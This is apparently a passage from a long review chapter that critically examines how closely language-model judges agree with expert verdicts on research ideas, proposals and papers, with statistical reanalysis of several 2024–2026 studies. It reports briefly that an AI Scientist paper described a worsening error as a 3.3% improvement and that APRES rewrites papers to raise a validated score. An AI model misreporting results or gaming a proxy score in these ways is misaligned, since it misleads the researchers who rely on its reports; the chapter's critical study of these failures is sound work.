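The prompted models often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as a mistake, so the figures far below 50% do not mean that the models prefer bad ideas. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the others would score 30%. When the researchers asked for a direct choice, the same models did better than chance, but their answers changed with the order of the two hypotheses and with the wording ("is A better than B?" or "is B worse than A?").

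The model in the bottom row is Qwen3-14B, which the researchers trained on other scientists' ratings. It reached 62–67% in social science. A version trained only on chemistry, where there were few ratings, reached just 48% on feasibility. Expert ratings are therefore partly predictable, given enough examples from the field.

However, a model can predict scientists' taste without recognising good ideas. The scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible, more probable and less novel. The trained model's prompt includes the scientist's own hypotheses, so the model could gain accuracy by measuring this resemblance. A discovery loop that used the model's probability score might then drift towards what scientists in the field already believe.

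### Is 61% the right yardstick?

Hardly any hypothesis in the survey had two expert raters, so it provides no measure of how often experts agree with each other. Bao and colleagues instead estimated human agreement from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When reviewers scored one paper in a pair above the other, a second set of reviewers ranked the pair the same way 61.0% of the time. Bao and colleagues conclude that their trained model exceeds this level and that existing automated judges do not.

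The second half of that conclusion depends on the question format. When asked to choose directly, o4-mini Deep Research reached 61% on both novelty and probability, level with the reviewers, although its answers were unstable.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with the trained model is that the reviewers scored finished papers, many in computer science, while the model compared short machine-written hypotheses, mainly in biology and medicine. Submissions may differ more in quality than five hypotheses about one puzzle, which would make them easier to rank. The model was also trained on thousands of ratings on the same scale, and reviewers receive no such training.

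Another difference favours the model. One scientist scored both hypotheses in each pair, but different people usually reviewed the two conference papers. A mediocre paper with a generous reviewer can outscore a good paper with a strict one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes 61% lower than the true upper limit of human agreement, and call it a floor.

The normal curve gives an idea of how much this matters. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, they put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability:

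agreement = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

An agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. If a quarter of all variation in scores came from differences in how strict reviewers are, reviewers who each scored both papers would agree about 65% of the time, which is in the middle of the trained model's range in biology.

A judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because each expert's ratings contain individual noise, while a judge that predicts their shared opinion adds none. If the correlation between reviewers is 0.34, a perfect predictor of their average opinion would correlate at √0.34, or 0.58, with a single reviewer and agree with that reviewer on about 70% of pairs. The judge would not need to know anything that the experts as a group do not. A second scientist would have to rate the same hypotheses to show whether 62–69% agreement is good.

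### Research questions that judges find less obvious than experts do

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had experts and judges assess the same items. Their benchmark contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work that inspired each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and whether they address a gap in the literature.

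For 50 cases, two experts compared the question from the published paper with the best of five from GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness alone, without knowing which was which. The best question was the one a judge scored highest. One expert preferred the published question in 39 cases and the generated one in 7, while the other preferred the published question in 28 and the generated one in 19. Gemini chose the published question in 4 cases and the generated one in 41, and DeepSeek chose the published question in 9 and the generated one in 26. The remaining cases were ties.

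The researchers report only how often the verdicts matched. Their counts also reveal how often matches would occur by chance, and so give Cohen's κ:

| Pair | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Gemini and expert 1 | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemini and expert 2 | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek and expert 1 | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek and expert 2 | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |
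| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |

The gap between 22% and 60% comes mostly from opposite overall preferences. Both experts usually favoured the published question and both judges usually favoured the generated one, so an expert and a judge could rarely agree. The judges' choices also barely predicted which cases an expert would decide in favour of GPT-5.5. One expert's choices predicted the other's only a little better, and with 50 cases the difference between a κ of 0.21 and one of 0.05 is uncertain.

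Selection explains part of the judges' preference for generated questions. If all six questions were equally good and a judge scored them at random, the highest-scoring of the five generated questions would still beat the single published one five times in six, or 83% of the time, ignoring ties. Gemini's top-scoring generated question won 82% of the time, so Gemini may rate a typical GPT-5.5 question about as non-obvious as the published one and prefer the winner only because it was the best of five. This effect can't explain the experts' verdicts, because they saw one question of each kind and mostly preferred the published one.

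The judges' ratings also depended on whether they saw the questions separately or together. Both judges rated the best GPT-5.5 question above the published one in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question alone, and in 49.1% when they saw all six side by side.

The experts said that many generated questions copied the form of a research gap but stayed close to one background paper. A judge can detect this when prompted to. When Gemini scored how closely questions were tied to a single source, with 0 as the broadest, GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the published ones 0.47. Gemini's non-obviousness score apparently did not reflect this weakness. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that current evaluations of novelty leave out narrowness.

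The experts' preference also calls for some caution. The papers were among the most-cited tenth in their subfields, so an expert may have recognised a question and known that it had led to influential work. The model that reconstructed each published question was also given the paper's main idea, which GPT-5.5 did not have.

### Ranking student proposals

The task in *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) is close to that of a search, which has to choose among several candidates for one problem. Thirty-five student teams wrote one-page proposals on 20 questions about language technology and machine learning, and revised them a week later. Human reviewers and four models scored the 70 proposals from 1 to 5 and ranked those that addressed the same question. The table compares each judge with the average of the human panel.

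| Judge | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ | Same first choice | Average error in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 55% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 60% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.02 | 0.07 | 30% | 0.58 |
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.61 | 70% | 0.57 |

Scores close to the panel's do not guarantee a similar ranking. Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as an individual reviewer's, but its ranking was almost unrelated to the panel's. Most proposals received middling scores, so a judge that always gives middling scores will usually be close. Claude scored proposals 0.83 points too low on average, but it agreed with the panel's first choice more often than any other model did.

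The differences in first choices amount to only a few questions out of 20. GPT-4.1 matched the panel on 11 questions, Claude on 12 and individual reviewers on 14. With an average of 3.5 proposals per question, guessing would match the panel at least 29% of the time, about as often as Qwen did. Since 35 teams covered the 20 questions, at least five questions had only one team. The task there was to tell a first draft from its revision, which is unlike the choices made in a search.

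The human row probably overstates how well people agree. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues compared each reviewer with the same panel average used for the models, so the average appears to include the reviewer's own score. If three reviewers' scores were completely unrelated, each would still correlate with the panel's average at 1/√3, or 0.58. The reported correlation for individual reviewers' scores is also 0.58, against 0.42 for GPT-4.1. The reviewers may still have agreed to some extent, because a larger panel would inflate the correlation less. But comparing each reviewer with the average of the others would be fairer, and it might narrow or close the gap between the models and people.

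GPT-4.1 also scored proposals written with AI assistance 0.13 points higher than the rest, averaged over all ratings, whereas the human panel rated the two groups equally. The largest difference was in breadth of application, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher and the panel scored them 0.16 points lower. The evidence for a bias is weak, because only one of the 20 questions had proposals of both kinds. GPT-4.1's higher scores might be due to the questions the AI-assisted teams were given.

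GPT-4.1 scored the proposals more leniently than the expert panel did. It gave 60 of the 70 an overall score of at least 4, while the panel's average reached 4 for only 17. If a loop kept every proposal that GPT-4.1 scored 4 or higher, at least 43 of the 60 it kept would fall below that threshold on the panel's average, even if all 17 were among them.

### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

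*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The paper's system looks for unusual combinations of concepts from research on language models. An automated pipeline then develops some of the ideas, runs experiments and writes reports, which GPT-5.5 judges in pairs.

To check this judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair of reports, and each of the ten pairs received five votes. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the votes (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%), while two experts comparing the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The judge also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would match the majority on at least eight pairs about once in 18 attempts.

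The interval around the judge's 68% agreement with the experts includes 58%, the rate at which experts agree with each other, so the judge may be no closer to an expert than another expert is. Even a real lead would not be surprising, because a judge can get one by matching the majority vote. With five votes per pair and 58% agreement between voters, a judge that always matched the majority would agree with between 72% and 78% of the votes, the most any judge could achieve on these pairs. By that standard 68% is a good result, but ten pairs are too few to establish it.

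Artiles and colleagues then use GPT-5.5 to judge a tournament of short idea descriptions, based on whether the ideas are coherent but unlikely to occur to researchers in the field. Their system won 55.6% of its matches overall and 72.2% when only the top half of each method's ideas were kept. They conclude that its advantage is larger among the best ideas. That conclusion depends entirely on GPT-5.5's judgments, which the experts had validated only on completed reports and under other criteria.

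A much larger study, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result. It gave 24 systems the same titles and abstracts and asked each for a research proposal. In over 6,000 blind comparisons, 105 computer science researchers chose between two proposals. Fourteen language models judged the same pairs. On overall quality, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 72.6%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 59.5%. Guessing would give 50.6%.

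The best judge's 16-point lead over the reported agreement between two researchers is not good evidence that it outperforms a researcher, because the two percentages are probably not on the same scale. The reported agreement between researchers is only 56.8%, lower than the figure for any of the 14 judges. But the study also reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.61 for overall quality, where, as with κ, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If guessing produced 50% agreement between researchers, 56.8% would imply an α of only about 0.14. The researchers could also vote for a tie or reject both proposals, and how those votes are counted can shift such percentages considerably.

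Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that current judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. Individual votes were noisy, but the ranking of the 24 systems was very stable. Rankings recalculated from a random half of the voters correlated with the full ranking at 0.98 on average, because hundreds of votes per system cancel out most of the noise. This helps when comparing systems, as Google's experts did when they ranked Co-Scientist's output against other models'. A discovery loop has to choose between individual ideas without the benefit of this averaging.

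### Why the results differ

Small samples explain some of the conflict between the studies. The interval from 54% to 80% in *The Alien Space of Science* includes the percentages for every judge in *Ideation Arena* and for most of the direct choices in the survey of preprint authors. Only the study of non-obviousness has clearly lower percentages, partly because it allowed a tie as a third verdict.

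*Ideation Arena* comes closest to ruling out other causes, since all its judges assessed the same proposals. Accuracy on overall quality varied by 13 percentage points between judges. Newer or larger models were not always more accurate. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 64.6%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 68.8%. Across the studies, model age explains even less, since the judges that disagreed most with experts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are newer than the three that performed modestly in the survey. Even more capable models have appeared since, and these studies don't show how well they would do.

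How closely judges match experts also depends on the criterion. The best judge in *Ideation Arena* was right on 72.6% of pairs for overall quality, 68.5% for novelty and 64.6% for feasibility. In the study of student proposals, the models came closest to the panel on detail and clarity, which a reader can assess from the page. Assessing novelty or feasibility requires knowing what others have already tried and what tends to go wrong. Experts find that hard too. In *Ideation Arena*, they agreed least on those two criteria, though only by two or three percentage points.

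Whether a person or a machine produced the idea may matter more than any of this. In *Ideation Arena* and in the survey, every idea came from a machine, so judges and experts could not disagree about how machine ideas compare with human ones. The study of non-obviousness did compare the two, and there judges and experts had opposite preferences. Writing style is unlikely to be the reason, because a language model had also worded the published questions. The disagreement seems to be about which questions are worth asking. If judges overrate a kind of question that models tend to write, a validation set containing only model output may not reveal the bias, because every score would rise by a similar amount.

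All these percentages depend on how much the ideas differ in quality. Elo ratings in *Ideation Arena* range from 675 to 1,294. An expert would prefer the top system's proposal to the bottom system's about 97% of the time, and a judge needs little insight to agree, because the weakest systems wrote little more than abstracts. The top two systems are 17 points apart, so experts would prefer the higher-rated one only 52% of the time. The published accuracy averages over easy and hard pairs, whereas the judges in the survey faced mostly hard ones, because all five hypotheses addressed the same puzzle.

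### How many top-scored items do the experts see?

Many discovery benchmarks include a smaller validation, often in an appendix, in which people relabel a sample of a model's decisions. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether each of their reconstructed research questions matched its paper, and it approved 98%. People then checked 50 random questions and approved all of them. The true error rate is therefore probably below 6%, which is low enough for building a dataset.

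Such a check reveals little about rare decisions. Gemini rejected only one question in 50, so the human sample would contain about one rejection, and perhaps none. The same applies to the highest scores. If experts relabel m random items, the expected number from the top share p is m × p, and the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)^m:

| Items relabelled | Expected from the top 10% | Expected from the top 1% | Chance of none from the top 1% |
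|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | under 0.01% |

A sample of 200 items can measure a judge's overall error rate to within a few percentage points, but it may contain only two items from the judge's top 1%, the ones a search would keep. If the judge were wrong about half of its top 1%, both items would still look fine a quarter of the time.

Researchers can deliberately include rare items more often than they occur naturally. Few real hypotheses claim no effect. To validate a program that detects the ones that do, Bao and colleagues had two people check 100 examples that make this claim and 100 that do not. The labels were correct in all 200 cases. But a model wrote these examples on request, and they may be clearer than natural ones.

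The large panels don't solve the problem either. The researchers chose hypotheses for variety in the survey and drew pairs at random in *Ideation Arena*, so neither study singled out the candidates a judge scored highest. Experts saw candidates picked for high scores in only two of the five studies. In the study of non-obviousness, they preferred the published question to the one the judge had picked from five. They did not assess the other four, so it remains unknown whether the judge's selection had helped.

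In the other case, *The Alien Space of Science* selected far more strictly. Two small trained models scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three concepts, one for how well the concepts fit together and the other for how likely existing researchers were to combine them. The system kept the best 300. A random sample would need about 112,000 combinations to include ten of those on average. Artiles and colleagues instead had ten experts rate ten of the selected ideas and ten from random combinations. The selected ideas averaged 4.03 for overall quality and the random ones 3.75. Each idea had a single rating, so a difference of 0.28 could easily be chance. The ratings are also provisional, because experts may think less of an idea once somebody has carried it out.

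## Judges compared with past decisions on scientific papers

Scientific conferences have already collected expert verdicts on thousands of finished papers, so developers can test a judge against those verdicts without recruiting a panel. Some have tested rankers of research ideas this way. The best-documented case is the Automated Reviewer, the judge in The AI Scientist. That system, built by the company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them.

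### How the Automated Reviewer decides

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. The language model o4-mini reads a paper's text and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It lists strengths and weaknesses, gives scores and recommends acceptance or rejection. The system repeats this five times with the same prompt. The same model then acts as area chair, weighing the five reviews and making a final decision. Any bias in o4-mini will therefore affect all five reviews and the decision.

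The reference labels come from ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the judge accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers chose this version after comparing several models, prompts and techniques. It scored 0.77 in that comparison and 0.69 on 1,000 papers. The drop could be due to chance, but a drop is also expected when people pick the best of several noisy results, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

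Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, tested an earlier version, based on GPT-4o, on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. Its balanced accuracy was 0.65, against 0.66 for people. Its scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.18, while two reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14. An average is less noisy than a single score, so this difference is weak evidence that the model agrees with reviewers better than they agree with each other, as the paper suggests. If two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer would correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, slightly better than the model did.

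### Where the human figure comes from

Both papers take their human baseline from an experiment at NeurIPS. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, explain that they picked 10% of submissions at random and sent two copies of each to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. These were the decisions on the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out:

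| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a later paper on the experiment, notes that this matches the result of a smaller experiment in 2014.

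Yamada and colleagues computed a score from these counts by leaving out 118 withdrawn papers and treating the first committee's decisions as correct. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted (48%) and rejected 462 of the other 558 (83%). The average of the two rates is 65.4%, so the published 0.66 should be 0.65. Leaving out withdrawn papers lowers the human score slightly, because authors mostly withdrew papers that both committees were about to reject. Counting them as rejected by both committees gives 0.67.

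These corrections are small. It matters more that the people and the model judged papers from different conferences. *The Review Lottery* (2026) offers some reassurance. It estimates noise in ICLR reviewing by simulating pairs of committees, and with three reviewers per committee the simulation matches the 23.0% that NeurIPS observed.

The model also judged accepted ICLR papers in their final form, revised after review, but rejected ones as originally submitted. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced a slight bias. Final copies also normally name their authors, while submissions are anonymous. Unless the researchers removed such clues, the model's input contained hints about the decision that the NeurIPS committees never had.

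### Committees agree least about the best papers

NeurIPS honours its best papers with a talk or a "spotlight". The first committee chose 29 of the 882 papers for these honours and the second chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Cohen's κ between the two committees' decisions is 0.34 for acceptance and 0.08 for the honours.

This does not prove that reviewers are worse at judging excellent papers. If the two committees' opinions were jointly normal, with the correlation of about 0.56 implied by the acceptance figures, they would agree on about six of the honoured papers, and agreement on only three could be due to chance. Agreement falls at the top for the same reason that a judge's correlation falls among the items it scores highest.

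Honours are very noisy labels for testing whether a judge recognises the best few papers. Past decisions work better for testing whether it can tell the top quarter of submissions from the rest. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that decisions would be more arbitrary at a much more selective conference.

### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

ICLR's reviews and decisions are public, so a language model's training data may include them. The model could then reproduce a memorized decision instead of judging the paper. Yamada and colleagues therefore tested o4-mini separately on papers from 2017–2024 and on papers from 2025, which are newer than its training data.

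| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committee, as published | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The drop from 0.69 to 0.66 may come from memorised decisions, but it could also be chance, given the margins of error (0.04 and 0.03). The 2025 figure is safer because memorised decisions cannot have raised it. Yamada and colleagues found no significant difference from the human figure, but given their sample sizes, the true difference could be anywhere from about six percentage points in favour of people to five in favour of the model.

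These figures also provide little evidence about ranking. The published AUC for the Automated Reviewer is almost exactly what its false positive and false negative rates would give, which suggests that the researchers calculated it from yes-or-no decisions rather than scores. If so, the AUC does not measure whether the reviewer can correctly rank the papers it accepts, which is necessary when searching for the best candidate.

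### What accuracy, F1 and the false positive rate hide

Accuracy, the share of decisions that match, is misleading when most papers are rejected. The second NeurIPS committee matched the first on 561 of the 764 papers that remained after withdrawals. Rejecting every paper would have matched the first committee on 558. Likewise, the Automated Reviewer's accuracy on the older ICLR papers was 0.65, the same as rejecting every paper would give.

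F1 avoids this problem by ignoring correct rejections. If TP is the number of papers that judge and reference both accept, FP the number that only the judge accepts, and FN the number that only the reference accepts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 from accepting every paper rises with the share of papers the reference accepts, while rejecting every paper gives an F1 of 0. Accepting everything would give 0.61 on the 2025 papers, 44% of which ICLR had accepted, and 0.42 on the NeurIPS papers, where the share was 27%. The first figure is well above the human committee's 0.49, so much of the model's lead over people on F1 comes from the easier mix of papers.

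The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the judge accepts. For the NeurIPS committee it was only 17%, but there were so many rejected papers that these mistakes made up 96 of its 195 acceptances. The rate also depends on how strict the judge is. When Yamada and colleagues told o4-mini to reject papers if unsure, its false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, while the share of accepted papers it missed rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Its AUC stayed at 0.70, so the stricter prompt made it no better at telling accepted papers from rejected ones.

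The next table holds the error rates of the 2025 Automated Reviewer and the NeurIPS committee fixed and varies only the share of papers that deserve acceptance.

| Share deserving acceptance | Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Correct among those it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | Automated Reviewer | 0.63 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 44% | Human committee | 0.68 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 27% | Automated Reviewer | 0.57 | 0.51 | 37% |
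| 27% | Human committee | 0.73 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 5% | Automated Reviewer | 0.50 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 5% | Human committee | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |

At 27%, most of the model's lead on F1 disappears. The 5% rows are closest to a discovery loop, where good candidates are rare. In those rows, 92% of the Automated Reviewer's acceptances would be mistakes, even though its balanced accuracy is unchanged. A stricter threshold would help, but it would also discard more good papers.

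### High agreement with a low κ

Lopsided labels also inflate agreement between people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported with enough evidence. If nearly all the criticisms in such a study are sound, two raters will often agree by chance.

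Suppose 98% of criticisms were sound and two raters, working independently, were each right 92% of the time. They would agree on 85% of criticisms. Two raters who labelled criticisms at random, but called the same share sound, would agree on more than 82%, so κ would be just 0.16.

The ratings can still be useful despite such a low κ. With equal numbers of sound and unsound criticisms, the same raters would still agree on 85%, but κ would rise to 0.71. Raw agreement barely distinguishes careful raters from raters who call almost everything sound, and κ makes careful raters look poor when very few criticisms are unsound. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting agreement separately for each label and including more items that are likely to be bad.

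Kim and colleagues object more broadly to validating reviewers by their verdicts, because two reviewers can both recommend rejection for different reasons, one sound and one mistaken. AI reviewers did well when judged on their criticisms instead. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made characteristic mistakes, such as misunderstanding a subfield's conventions or exaggerating minor issues.

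### When model reviewers agree with each other

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiment with language models as reviewers, and presented the result as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. Reliable here means that a second review of the same paper gives a similar verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. For example, a judge that scored papers only by their length would be perfectly reliable in this sense.

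Consistency limits how valid a judge can be, because very noisy scores cannot match true quality closely, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. When two human committees agree about a paper, they are probably responding to something in the paper, because they bring different knowledge and tastes to it. Two runs of one model share their training and prompt, so they may agree because they make the same mistake.

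Using models from different companies only partly solves this. In Kim and colleagues' study, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as reviewers, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. Some of this overlap may reflect real faults that the models are good at finding, but a panel of such models provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

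APRES also shows what can happen when a system optimises a validated score. It searches for a scoring rubric that predicts how many citations papers receive within a year, then repeatedly rewrites a paper to raise its score on that rubric, with instructions to leave the experimental results alone. The rubric's prediction error was 19.6% lower than that of the next-best method, and human experts preferred the rewritten papers 79% of the time. The rewriting probably makes papers clearer, but the rubric was validated on original papers, where clear writing may go with good research. Rewriting raises a paper's score without changing the research, so the new score may overstate the paper's future citations.

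### Does the validation cover machine-written papers?

People wrote the ICLR papers, but The AI Scientist uses its Automated Reviewer on papers it wrote itself, which tend to have different faults. One of these papers described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower values were better, and named the wrong computer hardware. The Automated Reviewer is given only the finished text, not the code or experiment logs, and Yamada and colleagues say it only partly identified this paper's real shortcomings.

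The scores also fall in a different range. In one set of runs, machine-written papers averaged between 1.1 and 3.4, depending on the topic and the model that wrote them, while accepted NeurIPS papers average around 6. The ICLR test measured whether the reviewer could separate accepted from rejected papers, so it provides little evidence on whether a paper that scores 3 is better than one that scores 2. Yet Yamada and colleagues rely on such differences when they conclude that newer models and more computing power produce better papers. In the computing-power comparison, each average combines 30 reviews of six papers, so treating the reviews as 30 separate results makes the average look more certain than it is.

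People outside the team formally reviewed only three of the machine-written papers. The researchers submitted them to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions, and told the reviewers that some papers were AI-generated, but not which. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted had the researchers not withdrawn it as planned. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The team also reviewed all three and thought none was good enough for the main conference.

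The Automated Reviewer's verdicts on the three papers are consistent with this. With its usual prompt, it rated all three below the standard of a main conference. With a prompt adjusted for workshops, it passed only the paper that the workshop favoured. However, a random choice of one paper would match the workshop's a third of the time, and the match would be even weaker evidence if the researchers adjusted the prompt after learning the workshop's decisions.

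Even the successful paper had a serious fault. The team checked the paper's code and found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data. The workshop reviewers mainly criticized the paper's reasoning and the narrow range of its experiments. A judge could match their verdict and still miss a fault that undermines the results.

Researchers chose the three workshop papers from 37 drafts by checking their fit with the workshop's theme, their code and their formatting, so the workshop did not test the papers the Automated Reviewer rated highest. Earlier in the process, other model judges decide which experiments to continue. GPT-4o, for example, compares results and plot quality to choose which experiment to build on next. These judgments determine which papers The AI Scientist writes, but the comparison with ICLR decisions did not cover them.

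## Judges tested on items whose answers or outcomes are known

Because human verdicts can be wrong, researchers also test judges on items whose answers are known. They hide the answer, let the judge choose between candidates and count how often it is right. Google tested Co-Scientist's ratings this way on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Other teams have used exam questions, benchmark results and published hypotheses.

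### Correct and incorrect answers

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) showed early on that a judge can agree well with people's preferences and still be poor at recognising correct answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each. When a question received both right and wrong answers, they paired one of each, which gave 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, style offers few clues about which is correct. The table compares accuracy on these pairs with agreement on MT-Bench, an older test based on human preferences.

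| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.5% | 64.3% |

GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it had answered the questions inconsistently. When Tan and colleagues built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead, Claude's accuracy fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's was 53.9%. A discovery loop that uses the same model to write and judge candidates may face the same difficulty.

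Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this scoring, a judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, one that always chose the first answer would score 0%, and one that guessed once and kept its guess would score 50%. They describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, but a judge with real skill can also score near 50% if its verdicts are inconsistent. Reward models avoid this penalty because they score each answer separately, which may partly explain why they did well (59% to 64%) against much larger prompted models.

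All these judges are long out of date. By early 2025, the reasoning model o3-mini had already reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

### Which research idea worked better?

A judge in a discovery loop has to predict which idea will work, which is harder than finding a mistake in an answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction on pairs of methods from AI conference papers. A pair might contain two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and the judge has to say which succeeds more often. Each pair comes from a single paper that compared the two methods on at least three benchmarks, and the winner is the method that did better on more of them.

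A language model extracted the ideas and results, and students checked the test pairs against the papers. In repeated checks of 400 pairs, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The final test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training data cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

The system searches for earlier papers on related ideas, summarises their full text and discards irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs then picks the winner. It was right on 77.0% of the test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary GPT-4.1 with the same search. Wen and colleagues conclude that untrained models do no better than guessing. But they counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of pairs, for example, it would have been right on about 65% of those.

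For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 pairs on topics they knew well. Five researchers saw each pair and spent about nine minutes on it.

| Predictor | Pairs correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues report that their system beat experts by seven pairs, which they describe as a large margin. Two equally accurate predictors whose mistakes were unrelated would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The system had the harder task, because it had to give the same answer when the order of a pair was reversed, while each expert answered only once. The evidence that experts find these predictions difficult is stronger, although with 45 pairs their true accuracy could be anywhere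 from 35% to 63%.

The experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin flip would agree with their panel's majority 69% of the time.

Experts can also agree with each other and be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experienced practitioners to predict the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The practitioners agreed with each other at a κ of 0.53, but only 48.5% of their predictions were right, and their κ with the real outcomes was −0.03. Taking a majority vote did not help, because they shared the same mistaken beliefs. A judge that reproduced their predictions perfectly would score very well against an expert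 panel but be useless for choosing which version to launch.

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for an earlier study. People had written about half of the ideas, and an AI model had written the rest. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat an existing method and was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the existing method won. If it won on about two-thirds of the pairs, always choosing it would have been just as accurate.

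### Does the judge rely on superficial features?

Winning ideas may often be newer, longer or more complicated, and a judge could use these features alone to pick winners. Wen and colleagues therefore split the test set by such features and compared accuracy across the parts. Accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, and the judge had only a slight bias towards longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on its choices.

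They then had a language model suggest 500 other features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, and kept 289 that were neither very common nor very rare among the winners. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature than the loser and 68.5% when it did not. Accuracy in the second group was below 62% for 34 of the features, including a focus on specific domains or tasks.

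Some difference is expected, because a good judge's picks should resemble the real winners. Wen and colleagues consider the system generally robust, which is a fair reading of the results on this test set. But the tests cover only published ideas, not ideas that a search has rewritten to sound more specialised.

### Predicting leaderboard positions

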